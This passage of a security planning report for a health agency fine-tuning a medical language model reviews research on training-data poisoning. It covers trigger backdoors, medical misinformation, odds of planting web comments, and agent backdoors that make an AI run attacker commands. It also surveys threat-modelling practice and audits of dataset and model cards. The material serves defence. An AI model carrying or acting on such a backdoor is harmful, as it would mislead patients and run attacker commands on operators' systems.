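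The figure of 250 documents is not a general rule. Souly and colleagues also continued training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters, teaching it to switch from English to German after a trigger. When they packed the poisoned examples together and used a low learning rate (which sets how far each training step moves the model), a strong effect took four batches of 1,024 examples, or about 4,000. Anthropic limits the 250-document result to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". A backdoor that produces gibberish would embarrass a health service, but it is much less dangerous than one that produces a believable wrong dose.

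An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything faces a different problem. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse models became at predicting clean text as the poisoned share of their training data grew. If ε is that share, the relative increase in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was roughly

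Δ ≈ C εᵃ

where C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. Doubling the poisoned share multiplies the damage by 2ᵃ, so here the share does matter. One plausible reason for the contrast is that a trigger phrase appears almost nowhere in the clean data, so nothing there teaches the model to ignore it. Ordinary language appears everywhere, and an attacker has to compete with all of it.

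### False statements about medicines

*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Nature Medicine, 2025) describes the experiment closest to the agency's work. Researchers from New York University and elsewhere replaced parts of The Pile, a large public collection of text, with medical misinformation. Corrupting as little as 0.001% of the training data significantly increased the risk of medical harm, according to a summary from NYU Langone Health. The poisoned models still did well on standard tests, Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports, so a good score on a medical exam wouldn't show the agency that its data is clean.

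If all the agency's pages were the same length, 0.001% of their text would be 20 pages. That figure isn't a reliable estimate of what an attacker would need, because the agency starts with a model already trained on a lot of text about medicines. A false dose for ibuprofen would also have to compete with thousands of accurate pages.

Rare medicines are more worrying because a handful of false pages could make up a large part of a model's training text about one of them. We infer this from word counts in the supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, where the names of specific medicines are among the rarest medical terms in The Pile. The agency can address the risk with little effort by having the pharmacist read every page about medicines that appear on only a few sites.

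The researchers also built a program that checks a model's answers against a knowledge graph, a database of known medical relationships. According to *Don't Trust Doctor LLM*, the program could catch about 90% of the harmful content. For doses, the agency's rule that they must come from the approved leaflet is safer, because it works whatever the model has learned. The rule doesn't help if the model recommends the wrong medicine and shows the correct leaflet for it.

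### Getting past the filters

An attacker who needs 250 documents in a training set has to publish many more, because developers discard most of what they collect from the web. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how likely a comment posted on someone else's website is to end up in a training set. The researchers looked for comment sections on about 182,000 pages from a public web crawl, then added poisoned comments to their own copies of pages and ran those copies through the filters of an open dataset.

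About 3.4% of the pages had comments. The program that extracts text from web pages kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those got through the filters:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

At those odds, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned ones into the dataset. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million. Most of the pages wouldn't accept a comment, so the attacker would post only about 6,300 comments. One person could do this with a program that posts automatically, although Graf and colleagues acknowledge that spam protection could stop many of the posts. Planting the text in online advertisements didn't work, because the advertisements don't appear in the extracted text.

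These odds apply to an attacker who doesn't know which sites will be scraped. An attacker who had the agency's list of 400 sites could target those that accept comments, and the agency's filters might be weaker than the ones in the study. The team has decided to scrape only the articles, which prevents poisoning through comments if the scraper can reliably tell an article from the comments below it. The team should also keep the list private until the scraping is finished.

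### Whether later training removes the poison

Developers normally train a raw language model further to make it a useful assistant, and this can weaken the effects of poisoning. Graf and colleagues trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on data that included text favouring one brand over another. Poisoning 0.1% of the training tokens raised the largest raw model's preference for the favoured brand by 19 percentage points. After further training on clean examples, 2.6 points of that increase remained. Larger models generally kept less of the effect than smaller ones.

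Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found nearly the opposite with a more dangerous backdoor, which made an AI agent run a command of the attacker's choice. They trained models with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then turned them into agents that run commands on a computer. They poisoned only the pretraining data.

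With 0.1% poison and a trigger that can occur naturally in a user's request, the largest model produced the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test requests, compared with 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest. Counting one success in 32 attempts is generous to the attacker, but Hu and colleagues argue that it is fair because a real agent would encounter the trigger many times.

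The amount of poison was also very large, since 0.1% in this experiment was about 500,000 documents. At the odds Graf and colleagues give, an attacker would have to try around 380 million pages to get that many into the data. When Hu and colleagues used only 2,500 documents, the agent produced the command on 1.4% of requests, but that figure comes from a single training run with a different, less effective trigger. A run with 20 times as much poison gave only 0.8%, so chance clearly affects the results at this level.

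The two teams planted very different behaviors, and a mild preference for a brand may be easier to train away than a rule tied to a trigger. Later training may remove some poison, but planners shouldn't rely on it.

Hu and colleagues' result also matters to the agency because somebody may have poisoned the training data of the model behind its own data-cleaning agent. Because developers can't guarantee clean data, Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's actions before they run. Besides giving its agent a temporary account, the agency could allow only the few commands needed to clean text and cut the agent off from the internet so that it can't download an attacker's program.

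### Why fine-tuning is different

The 250-document result comes from pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from scratch. Fine-tuning starts with a model whose behavior is already established, uses far fewer examples, often goes through them several times, and may use a different learning rate. Each of these differences can change how many poisoned examples an attacker needs.

Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned two existing models on sets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share. Whatever the size of the set, they needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples to make GPT-3.5 Turbo switch languages after a trigger more than 80% of the time. But when they changed only the learning rate, the number ranged from 20 to 90. A planner who doesn't yet know the training settings can't assume any particular number is safe.

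The order of the data also mattered. When the poisoned examples came first and many clean ones followed, the backdoor nearly disappeared. In another test, 50 to 100 corrective examples greatly weakened it. Those examples taught the model to answer German questions in English, the direct opposite of what the backdoor did. A defender would need to know what the backdoor does to write such examples.

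Even fewer examples can be enough when there is no trigger. *PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri et al., 2026) tried to make models insert a chosen name, place, animal or year whenever they did a certain task, such as writing a poem. Twelve models with 2 billion to 32 billion parameters were fine-tuned on ten poisoned examples mixed with 1,000 clean ones. With the version of the attack that worked best on each model, 11 of the 12 inserted the chosen content more than 70% of the time. The average rate over all versions was 38.8%. Larger models were not consistently safer, and the poisoned models' scores on standard tests barely changed.

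The experiment favoured the attacker because the clean examples all came from other tasks. The poisoned examples were the only poem-writing the models saw during fine-tuning, and the models saw them up to six times. The same thing could easily happen at the agency by accident. If one worker writes all ten answers about a rare medicine, no other answer contradicts them. The contract should therefore require at least two workers to write about each medicine, and the pharmacist should compare their answers.

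Access also differs, because anyone can publish a web page but fine-tuning examples usually come from a smaller group. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, identifies crowdsourced and community-contributed data as a way in for attackers because such data is hard to vet. Souly and colleagues note that researchers have studied attacks through contractors less than attacks through the web. An outsider might only need to get a job with the contractor. A worker who writes 250 of the agency's answers supplies several times the number that most of these attacks needed.

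The agency's 2 million web pages don't fit either kind of experiment very well. They look like pretraining data, but the agency will use them to further train an existing model. Until somebody tests that combination, it makes sense to plan for the smaller numbers.

### How much a filter helps

Filters for poisoned data have improved, at least for images. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes a filter for captioned images, tested on 19 poisoned datasets. It found at least 90% of the poisoned items in each dataset, while three other filters averaged 47%, 37% and 7%.

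A filter that removes about 90% of poisoned documents would leave about 25 of 250, fewer than the 100 that failed in Souly and colleagues' experiment. But an attacker who expected the filter could plant 2,500 and still get 250 through. Having to plant ten times as many documents would seriously hinder somebody posting comments by hand, but only slightly hinder somebody who has bought a site with 5,000 pages. The agency would also need a filter designed for text.

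Teams can also look for poison after training. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) proposes a way to audit fine-tuned models for the kind of attack that Sun and colleagues studied. The agency can decide later whether to run such an audit, but it has to choose most of the defences below before it collects any data.

### Planning assumptions for the agency

| Source | Who could poison it | What the attack would take | Defence to choose before collection |
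|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | A lone outsider | The price of a lapsed address | Check the owner on the day of scraping; visit twice, some days apart, and hold back pages that have changed |
| Comments on approved sites | A lone outsider | Thousands of automated posts, or a few hundred if the attacker knows the list of sites | Take only the articles; keep the list private until scraping ends |
| Contractor's answers | A worker, or somebody with a worker's password | Perhaps 10 to 90 answers | Give each worker a login; have two workers cover each medicine |
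| Hospital records | An insider, or an intruder in the hospital's systems | Permission to edit records; none of these experiments tested this | Agree who may edit the export, and have the hospital sign it |
| Labels and guidelines | An insider, or an intruder with an employee's login | One altered file | Require a second person to approve each change |
| Base model | Outsiders, through the web pages its developer collected; the developer's staff | 250 documents for gibberish; far more for a reliable attack on an agent | Prefer a developer that explains how it filters web data; restrict what the agent can do |

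Visiting each page twice is a version of Graf and colleagues' suggestion to compare copies of a page from different dates. It would catch a short-lived edit, but not an attacker who bought the site a year ago. It would also hold back pages that an honest publisher has corrected, so somebody needs time to review them.

The team now has better grounds for its likelihood scores. It raises M1 from 3 to 4 because one person could carry out the attack for very little money and a supplement seller would profit from it. It doesn't go to 5 because a cheap attack isn't necessarily common, and Carlini and colleagues found no real cases. It raises M3 from 1 to 2 because outsiders can reach a base model's training data and some backdoors survive later training. The medical director accepted M3 at the lower score, so the team has to ask for acceptance again.

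The experiments also suggest keeping a separate file for each source, instead of having the AI agent combine everything into one training set as the agency had planned. The agency could then train on the web pages first and the pharmacist-checked answers last, so that the most trustworthy data has the final influence on the model. The evidence for this is modest. In Souly and colleagues' experiment, nearly removing a backdoor took about 100,000 clean examples, and the agency will have only 10,000 answers. But separate files take almost no extra work if the team plans for them now.

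## Surveys, interviews and field studies of how teams plan for security

Researchers who run poisoning experiments give themselves access to the training data. Others have asked people in industry about who can access their data, which attacks worry them and how they deal with those attacks. Much of this work dates from before 2023, when few companies built anything on language models, so it is most useful as a baseline.

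### Early interviews and a first survey

Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives*, interviewed 28 organisations on behalf of Microsoft. At each one they spoke to the developer who led model building and the person responsible for security, who were sometimes the same person. None of the organisations was a start-up, 18 had more than 1,000 employees, and 22 worked in sensitive fields such as cybersecurity, healthcare, banking and government. They were probably more likely than most organisations to be ready for attacks on machine learning in 2020.

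Only five of the organisations had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, and only six were willing to assign staff to the problem. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. (The paper's introduction gives the figure as 25 of 28, apparently by mistake.) One security analyst worried mainly about phishing and malware, and said that attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic".

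When the interviewers asked which single attack would hurt the organisation most, ten chose poisoning and six chose model theft. The published answers add up to 29, so there is a counting error somewhere. Nobody chose an attack on the machine learning supply chain, even though poisoned data can easily arrive through a supplier. Some organisations may still have worried about suppliers, since each could pick only one attack. But many security analysts assumed that the popular machine learning toolkits were already hardened, and one respondent expected their machine-learning-as-a-service provider to handle security.

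In *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*, Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2022) interviewed 15 practitioners from European start-ups with fewer than 200 employees. They had also approached two multinationals, which both refused after internal risk assessments. They found participants through their own contacts, start-up databases, LinkedIn and email. Each participant described a project, drew its workflow and marked where somebody might attack it. The paper dates the interviews to 2019 but also says that the COVID-19 pandemic forced them online, so the year must be wrong.

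Eleven of the 15 practitioners presented their project as a sequence of steps, and five also placed it inside a larger product. Academic papers usually study a model on its own. The practitioners' view is closer to a data flow diagram and better suited to planning.

The practitioners also confused attacks on machine learning with ordinary security problems. When asked about backdoors in a model, one talked about malicious Python modules. Another thought an attacker would have to get through Google's cloud infrastructure to carry out a poisoning attack, although the poisoned data would arrive in user uploads.

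Bieringer and colleagues treat both answers as confusion, which seems a little harsh on the first, because a planner also has to consider malicious modules and the two kinds of attack often occur together. For example, the hijacked contractor account in row M5 of the health agency's register is an ordinary break-in that results in poisoned data. The answer about Google is a real mistake, because a team that believes this will guard its storage but ignore its upload button.

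Four of the 15 participants said that attacks on machine learning were somebody else's responsibility, such as the client's or another team's. Seven doubted anybody would have the motive or ability to attack them. One participant, whose users could upload images, wasn't concerned about poisoning because the company hadn't seen much of it yet.

Eight participants mentioned measures that make poisoning attacks harder, such as having a person check the data, but they had often introduced these measures for other reasons. If a team's documentation describes a manual check only as quality control, a later manager may cut it to save money without realising that it was also the main defence against poisoning.

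Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) followed up with an anonymous 32-question questionnaire in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*. They recruited many of the 139 unpaid respondents by contacting them directly in online machine learning communities. Twenty-four respondents had seen somebody get around an AI system or workflow at least once. Only five of their descriptions fitted an attack on machine learning, and two of those were poisoning.

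One of the two poisoning cases is close to the health agency's situation. Employees of a partner company who labeled training data felt threatened by automation and either stalled or sabotaged the work, which they could do without breaking into anything. The agency's list of adversaries includes a contractor's worker who cuts corners for money, but not one who wants the project to fail. The team should add that motive, since the contractor's staff are writing answers for a system that might replace people like them.

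We can't estimate how common poisoning is from two cases among 139 volunteers, and people can also mistake an accident for an attack. Another respondent described apparent poisoning, in which one family of malware came to dominate the training data, but the cause was a badly configured filter.

Among respondents who thought poisoning was irrelevant to them, the most common reason (14 answers) was that outsiders couldn't reach the data. Eight answers expressed doubt about the attacker. One respondent explained that the training data came from the company's own clinical studies, so interference was unlikely. That could be a sound entry in a trust model if somebody has checked who can edit the study records.

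The questionnaire also included an invented attack, in which a pattern in the training data deletes the finished model. Respondents as a group rated it less relevant than the real attacks, but some still reported high concern. A manager who asks staff to rate threats from a list should expect some unfounded concern too, and should ask for a reason with each rating.

### Who can reach the training data

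In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) tested whether the attackers in research papers resemble the ones that companies face. They listed what each of the six most studied attacks on AI requires the attacker to know or change, then asked practitioners whether a third party could gain that knowledge or make those changes in a real project. For poisoning, they asked who could access the training data and how much of it came from public sources.

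The questionnaire had 43 questions, and ten people from industry tested a draft of it. Between April and July 2023, 271 practitioners answered at least part of it, and 201 completed it. The researchers recruited through social media, personal contacts, Slack communities and LinkedIn, again without payment. About a third of the respondents worked at companies with fewer than 50 employees, and just over half had models in production. The researchers didn't send the questionnaire to people who said they worked only with tools such as ChatGPT.

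About 72% of respondents said that third parties had no access to their training data, and 6.6% said that the data was public. A dataset that third parties cannot access can still contain pages that anybody could have written. The published percentages imply that, among respondents with inaccessible data, at least 42% took some of it from public sources and about 10% took more than three-quarters of it from such sources.

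The researchers then compared these answers with the assumptions in published papers:

| Share of the training data | Poisoning papers in which the attacker alters this share | Backdoor papers in which the attacker alters this share | Practitioners who get this share from public sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 30.3% |
| Under 10% | 1 | 12 | 20.4% |
| 10% to 30% | 13 | 20 | Under 10.7% |
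| Over 30% | 3 | 0 | Under 30.3% |

The last two figures for practitioners are upper estimates, because the answer options didn't match the ranges in the papers. About a fifth of respondents skipped the question.

Grosse and colleagues conclude that many poisoning papers study a situation that is rare in practice, since most assume the attacker alters 10% to 30% of the data and few practitioners fall in that range. The table supports this less well than it seems to, because an attacker who can alter 40% of a dataset can also alter 20% of it, so the practitioners in the bottom row are exposed to these attacks too. The researchers reason the same way elsewhere in the paper about an attack that needs 5% of the data.

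A better argument for their conclusion is that the survey measured how much data came from public sources, and no single attacker controls all of those. Nearly 98% of the health agency's planned items are public web pages, which would put it in the bottom row. But an attacker who buys one average site controls only 5,000 of them, or about a quarter of 1%. An experiment in which the attacker alters a fifth of the data is a poor guide to what that attacker could do.

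Even a small share of public data can pose a significant risk, because Souly and colleagues needed only about 250 documents for a simple backdoor. A company that gets only 1% of its million documents from the web still has 10,000 public documents. The criticism of the older papers still holds, and it matters most for attacks meant to make a model worse at everything, where the effect does depend on the poisoned share.

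The survey also shows where the 250-document figure doesn't apply. An outsider can't plant documents in a dataset that takes nothing from outside, and 30% of respondents used no public data. More than half of the respondents' datasets had between 10 and 1,000 features per example, which makes them more like a spreadsheet or a tiny image than a collection of web pages. The 250-document figure comes from language models, so there is no good reason to apply it to a program that predicts machine faults from 50 sensor readings.

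It is more useful for planners to ask who can add or change even a few hundred items. The survey data cover only part of this question. Respondents were asked about a company's own employees and clients separately from third parties, and the analysis covers third parties. A saboteur with a labelling job at a partner company might not fit neatly into either group. Models made by somebody else can also carry poison, and 48% of respondents fine-tuned such models.

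The survey asked how easy it was to judge the quality of the training data and how easily an attack could be detected. Answers to both questions clustered in a bell shape around 50 on a scale from 1 to 100, and the researchers dropped the questions. Many people probably don't know whether they would notice poisoned data, though they can usually report who has a password. The researchers put the survey's margin of error at about 6%, which would be right for a random sample, but the respondents were volunteers whom the researchers could reach online.

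### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, February 2026) is a newer study, but its ten-minute industry survey had only 12 participants. The researchers recruited them through a university alumni site and posters at a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity, so the answers may be much older than the paper.

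Participants with education or work experience in security were more likely to be concerned about attacks on machine learning, while a background in machine learning made no significant difference. This is plausible, but the researchers ran six such comparisons on 12 people, and only one result would remain significant after a standard correction for multiple tests. That result concerns privacy, and the paper's text and table are inconsistent about whether it relates to education or work experience.

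Grosse and colleagues' 2022 survey, which had more than ten times as many participants, also found that people who knew about attacks on machine learning worried about them more. But in the 2023 survey, knowledge of AI security was not significantly related to who could access a company's data or model. Training people may therefore make them more worried without changing who can edit the dataset. One possible reason is that the people who answer such surveys don't decide who gets access. At the health agency, the data lead decides this, so security training would probably help more if given to the data lead than to the engineers who run the fine-tuning job.

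Kakkad and colleagues had students at Carnegie Mellon University solve hacking puzzles, including one in which they poisoned a chatbot's training data. The students found the puzzles engaging, but that is not evidence that they would later write better threat models.

Other recent figures are more about using AI tools than planning datasets. Gekker and colleagues cite a 2025 World Economic Forum report in which 37% of organisations said they had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deploying them. Such a process could range from a short form to a thorough review of the supplier's data. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues give a closer view of one firm, where seven staff rated three threat modelling methods that none of them had used.

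*S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026) reports on a July 2025 summit on government supply chains, where participants complained that they couldn't see what data AI models had been trained on and didn't know how to work around this. They thought a bill of materials for AI would help. They also worried that AI companies might break their contracts and train on customers' private data. The health agency has the same worry about its fine-tuning contractor, which would hold 40,000 patient records.

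### Introducing threat modelling in New York City

Most of these studies record what people believe or remember. In *The Battle for New York* (2018), Stevens, Votipka and colleagues also examined an organisation's logs, after teaching threat modelling to its security team. The organisation, New York City Cyber Command, defends the computer systems of a city government with more than 300,000 employees. Between June and November 2017, 25 of its 67 staff completed the study. They had nearly 15 years of experience on average, but none had used a threat modelling method before.

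The researchers taught a method from military planning called Center of Gravity. A user states an objective and picks the one asset on which everything else depends. The user then works out what that asset does, what it needs to do that, what could leave each need unmet, and who could cause that failure. At the health agency, the central asset might be the training set. It needs honest answers from the contractor, and that need goes unmet if somebody hijacks a worker's account.

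Each participant attended a one-hour class and then had an hour-long individual session to apply the method to their own job. Producing a defence plan took 37 minutes on average. Together the plans contained 147 measures, and participants considered 64% of these new or an improvement on existing defences. Two of the organisation's leaders reviewed the plans and thought that 24 of the 25 would deal with the threats described, but that only 16 were detailed enough to carry out immediately.

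After 30 days, 21 participants reported having implemented at least one measure, and 20 said they used ideas from threat modelling in their daily work. Of the five who did not use them, four said they were too busy with urgent tasks and one wanted more training.

The logs covered the first 120 days. Staff had added a second login step to 80 accounts, which stopped attackers from taking over five privileged accounts. They had also installed 1,331 sensors on previously unmonitored machines, which led to the detection of 541 intrusion attempts. In a one-day trial, outside researchers invited to look for flaws found three in a public web server.

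These results show that the new defences were useful, but not how much threat modelling contributed, because the study had no comparison group. A sensor on an unmonitored machine will detect intrusion attempts regardless of why someone installed it, and a second login step was already standard advice. A firm order from management to fix well-known gaps might have achieved as much. Stevens and colleagues reply that the organisation already followed the applicable security standards and still hadn't taken these steps. Their point is fair, and it suggests that an hour spent on one's own system can prompt action that a general checklist doesn't.

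Two of the results carry over to training data, although none of this work involved it. Staff began to verify the integrity of every software update from outside vendors, much as the health agency plans to do with its base model. Four participants realised that their work depended too heavily on personal relationships instead of written policies. One feared that the people involved could be replaced after a political change, ending the cooperation. The proposed remedies included a written agreement with law enforcement agencies on sharing information about threats.

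The second result is about a trust model, although nobody called it one. If the hospital warns the agency about problems only because its data manager is friendly with the agency's data lead, the warnings may stop when either of them changes jobs. The agency should write the duty to warn into its contract with the hospital, and name a role instead of a person.

### Time, outdated documents and unclear ownership

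*Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations* (Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 13 security staff at seven large organisations in fields such as finance, transport and energy. The interviews ran from August 2022 to February 2023. The Dutch National Cyber Security Centre paid for the research and supplied the contacts. Their complaints about threat modelling are more convincing than their praise, because most of the interviewees advocated it and none came from an organisation that had tried it and given up.

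The participants agreed that a team should start threat modelling early and repeat it, but they made most of their threat models once and rarely updated them. In the 2021 study of cyber-physical systems, by contrast, most participants said they kept theirs current. Security teams in the Dutch organisations had a backlog of high-risk applications that were already running, so they had little time for new projects. By the time they examined a running system, some of its problems were too hard to fix.

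Outdated documentation also caused delays. Participants said that the design documents they received were almost never up to date, so sessions often began with people redrawing the system. The health agency will have the same problem once the pipeline engineer has changed the scraper a few times, unless each change includes updating the diagram.

Following up on threats was harder than finding them. It usually fell to the development team, whose product owner might have other priorities. One participant thought that assuming another team would act was a bigger problem than drawing diagrams differently. A similar assumption appeared at the start-ups, where one participant called the security of machine learning a "concern of the other teams", and among the organisations that relied on their service providers.

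The owner column in the health agency's register is meant to prevent this, but naming an owner doesn't give that person any time. The non-adopters in New York had learned the method and still put urgent work first. The agency should therefore also estimate how many hours each response will take and get the owner's manager to agree to them. If the pharmacist's manager can spare only ten hours for checking answers, the team needs to know before it signs the contract for 10,000 answers.

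Most of the Dutch participants preferred to persuade teams rather than force them. One predicted that under compliance rules people would stop writing things down. This is a serious objection to Europe's documentation rules, but the interviews can't show whether the prediction is right. Most of these organisations had taken up threat modelling by choice, so the sample lacks teams that would do nothing without a rule.

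Participants also recalled a case in which threat modelling during procurement later prevented a ransomware attack. This is a single anecdote, but one of the few reports of a benefit from work done before a system existed. Participants generally found the benefits hard to measure, and one called the value of threat modelling "an article of faith".

Surveys can also mislead about which methods people use, because a team that names a method may not follow it in full. Shostack + Friends' *State of Threat Modeling 2024-2025* describes a community survey with input from more than 60 organisations, in which 88% of respondents named STRIDE as part of their company's approach. The Dutch organisations mostly used STRIDE too, but as a loose prompt for discussion. Threat Modeling Connect's *How many threat models does your team create in a year?* reports that most companies produced between 10 and 100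 threat models a year, regardless of their size.

Thompson, McLaughlin and colleagues (2024), in *There are rabbit holes I want to go down*, avoided this problem by watching people work. Medical device companies wouldn't share their designs, so the researchers made up three devices: an insulin pump, a surgical robot and a DNA sequencer. Between January 2022 and July 2023, they gave each of 12 security experts diagrams of two of the devices and asked them to identify threats and responses.

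The experts sometimes began with a defence or a danger to the patient and worked back to the threat, and they often followed the device through a typical use. They didn't work through a list in order. They drew heavily on past experience and considered the different ways a hospital might set up the same device. They agreed that patient safety was essential but weren't sure how to fit it into methods designed for security.

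The study didn't measure whether experts who work this way find more threats than people who follow a strict procedure. Students who copied them might do worse because they have less experience. A mixed team can use both approaches. The health agency's pharmacist could start with a real overdose and ask how the model might have caused it. The security engineer can then go through the STRIDE categories to look for threats that no one on the team has seen.

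## Audits of dataset and model documentation

The security staff in the Dutch study complained about outdated design documents, but they could ask the developers what had changed. A team that downloads a dataset or model from a sharing site often has only the page that came with it. The health agency will choose its base model based largely on such a page. An engineer has also found a public dataset of medical questions and answers that would save some of the contractor's fees. Before relying on the documentation for either, the agency needs to know what such pages usually contain and how often they are right.

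### What datasheets and data cards ask

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every dataset should come with a datasheet, as electronic components do. The datasheet's questions follow the life of a dataset, from why it was created to how it is maintained. The paper advises creators to read all the questions before collecting any data, while the answers can still change the plan.

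In *Data Cards*, Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson (2022) describe a similar document that they developed at Google with 12 teams. Its short summaries cover 31 aspects of a dataset for readers including engineers, lawyers and product managers. In an internal study, 30 experts quickly found examples of bad documentation but couldn't name one excellent example.

Several of the datasheet questions are useful for security, but each leaves a gap.

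| Datasheet question | What a security reviewer can learn | What the reviewer still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Who created the dataset, and for whom? | Whose honesty and skill the buyer relies on | Who else can change the files |
| Who collected the data, and how much did they earn? | Whether contractors or crowdworkers had access | Which person supplied which item |
| Does the dataset rely on outside resources, and will they stay the same? | Whether the buyer of a lapsed web address could change the content | Whether today's content matches the original, unless there are hashes |
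| Over what period did the collection take place? | Whether it ended before a reported break-in | When the collectors obtained each item |
| Did the creators keep the raw data? | Whether somebody could redo the cleaning | Who made each change |
| Can other people contribute, and does anyone check what they add? | Whether an outsider could add poisoned items | What the check would miss |
| Is there a list of errors, and a contact for the maintainer? | Where to report a suspicious item | Whether the maintainer will warn users about tampering, and how quickly |

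Gebru and colleagues write that datasheets are not meant for tracking provenance or versions, or as proof of what a dataset contains. But the EU's AI Act now asks for datasheets that describe provenance, so a provider who answers only the original questions may not give enough information. Recording each source's address and the time of collection, as ETSI recommends, would fill one of the gaps.

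The person writing the datasheet may not know the answers. *MT-Adapted Datasheets for Datasets* (2020) adapts the template for people documenting datasets they didn't create. It warns that they will rarely know much about how the creators collected and cleaned the data, and it drops several questions about maintenance. These questions matter most for security. If the agency writes its own datasheet for the public question set, it should leave answers it doesn't know blank instead of guessing.

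### What auditors found in dataset cards

*Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) examined all 24,065 datasets that were on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models and datasets, in March 2023. About 58% had a file for a dataset card, but nearly half of those files were empty, so only 30.9% of the datasets had any documentation on the site. The documented datasets accounted for 95% of downloads.

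Popular datasets also had fuller cards. Of the 100 most downloaded datasets with cards, 86% had something in all five recommended sections, compared with 7.9% of those with no downloads. But the section on social impact, biases and limitations made up only 2.1% of the text in the top 100 cards.

The audit used a program that looked for section headings with text under them, so its results are weak evidence of the text's quality. When five people rated 150 of the cards, the average score was 2.92 out of 5 for describing the dataset, but only 1.21 for explaining how the creators had processed the data. A reviewer looking for tampering needs that explanation more than the general description.

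*The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) reports a manual check of 321 dataset cards. The cards had all the main headings, because Hugging Face's template supplies them, but only 17% had content about the dataset's creation, and 18% had content in the entry on who produced the source data.

Medical datasets don't seem to be an exception. *VIDS* (2026) gives four well-known public collections of medical images an average provenance score of 8%. Three of the four don't record who made each annotation. The paper promotes its own documentation standard, and datasets created before a standard existed will naturally score badly against it. Still, anyone can check that the annotation records are missing. The agency shouldn't assume that its hospital keeps better records.

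Even a very good datasheet can leave out problems in one part of a dataset. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) examines a collection of online speech from four countries and calls its documentation otherwise exemplary. In the Kenyan part, agreement between annotators had a kappa of only 0.13, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The documentation described the collection as a whole, so a reader could easily have assumed that the Kenyan labels were as reliable as the rest. The agency's 400 websites could have the same problem, so the agency should keep a short record for each site as well as one datasheet for all 2 million pages.

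### Model cards and bills of materials since 2022

A model card may be the only public account of the data behind a model. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) studied 74,970 models that were on Hugging Face in October 2022. Fewer than half (32,111) had a card. Of these cards, 74.3% had a section on training, 17.4% on limitations and 15.4% on evaluation.

Many of the training sections listed only settings such as the batch size. About a third of the training sections (32.7%), or roughly a quarter of all the cards, discussed the training data.

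Liang and colleagues also ran an experiment in which a Hugging Face employee wrote cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. Each card took about 40 minutes to write, and downloads rose moderately compared with similar models. The result is encouraging for developers who want more users, but less reassuring for security, because the employee had not developed the models. People may have responded to the presence of a detailed card even though its writer had no first-hand knowledge of the training data.

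Model cards have become more common since then. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) reports that 67% of about 2 million models had a card, and that the median card was about 238 words long. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reports that 498 of the 500 most downloaded models in January 2026 had one. About three-quarters of the 500 had information on safety, but it was often buried in a general description.

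Safety information in model documentation rarely covers who could have changed the training data. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) sorts the contents of 100 model cards into 11 recurring categories. These include training data, bias and safety evaluation, but none is about access to the data or protection against tampering. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, computing needs and test scores.

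Training datasets are often unnamed too. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) examined about 152,000 models that had at least one "like" in August 2025 or were the parents of such models. They could link only 26% of these models to an identifiable dataset, even when they counted datasets named by a parent model. They couldn't match 2,321 of the 12,514 different dataset names they found to a dataset on the site, so a reviewer who sees one of those names in a model card still can't find the data.

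The largest recent audit, *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026), used an OWASP program to generate a bill of materials for each of 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads. The average completeness score was 54 out of 100, and no model scored above 69. Every bill had a serial number and a version, but only 39% named a training dataset and 10% had an assessment of safety risks.

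Nearly every bill also had a description of the model, but only 211 of the 97,940 descriptions contained more than placeholder text. A buyer who checks only whether the description field is filled would pass almost all of the bills.

Some of the gaps probably arose because the program missed information that developers had documented. Eleven fields, including intended use and test metrics, were empty in every bill, although model cards often include test scores. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the program's extraction method may affect the results. The audit is therefore better evidence of what a buyer can collect automatically than of what developers have written down.

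Gebru and colleagues oppose automating documentation, because the main benefit of a datasheet for its creators is having to think about the answers. They are right about reasons and assumptions, which a program can't supply unless somebody has recorded them, but people learn little from typing 2 million timestamps. The agency can have the scraper record addresses, times and hashes, and have the data lead explain in writing why the team chose each site.

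### How often a filled field is wrong

Most of these audits check whether a field is filled in. The licence is one of the few fields whose accuracy auditors can often check too, by comparing the label on a sharing site with what the dataset's creators wrote elsewhere.

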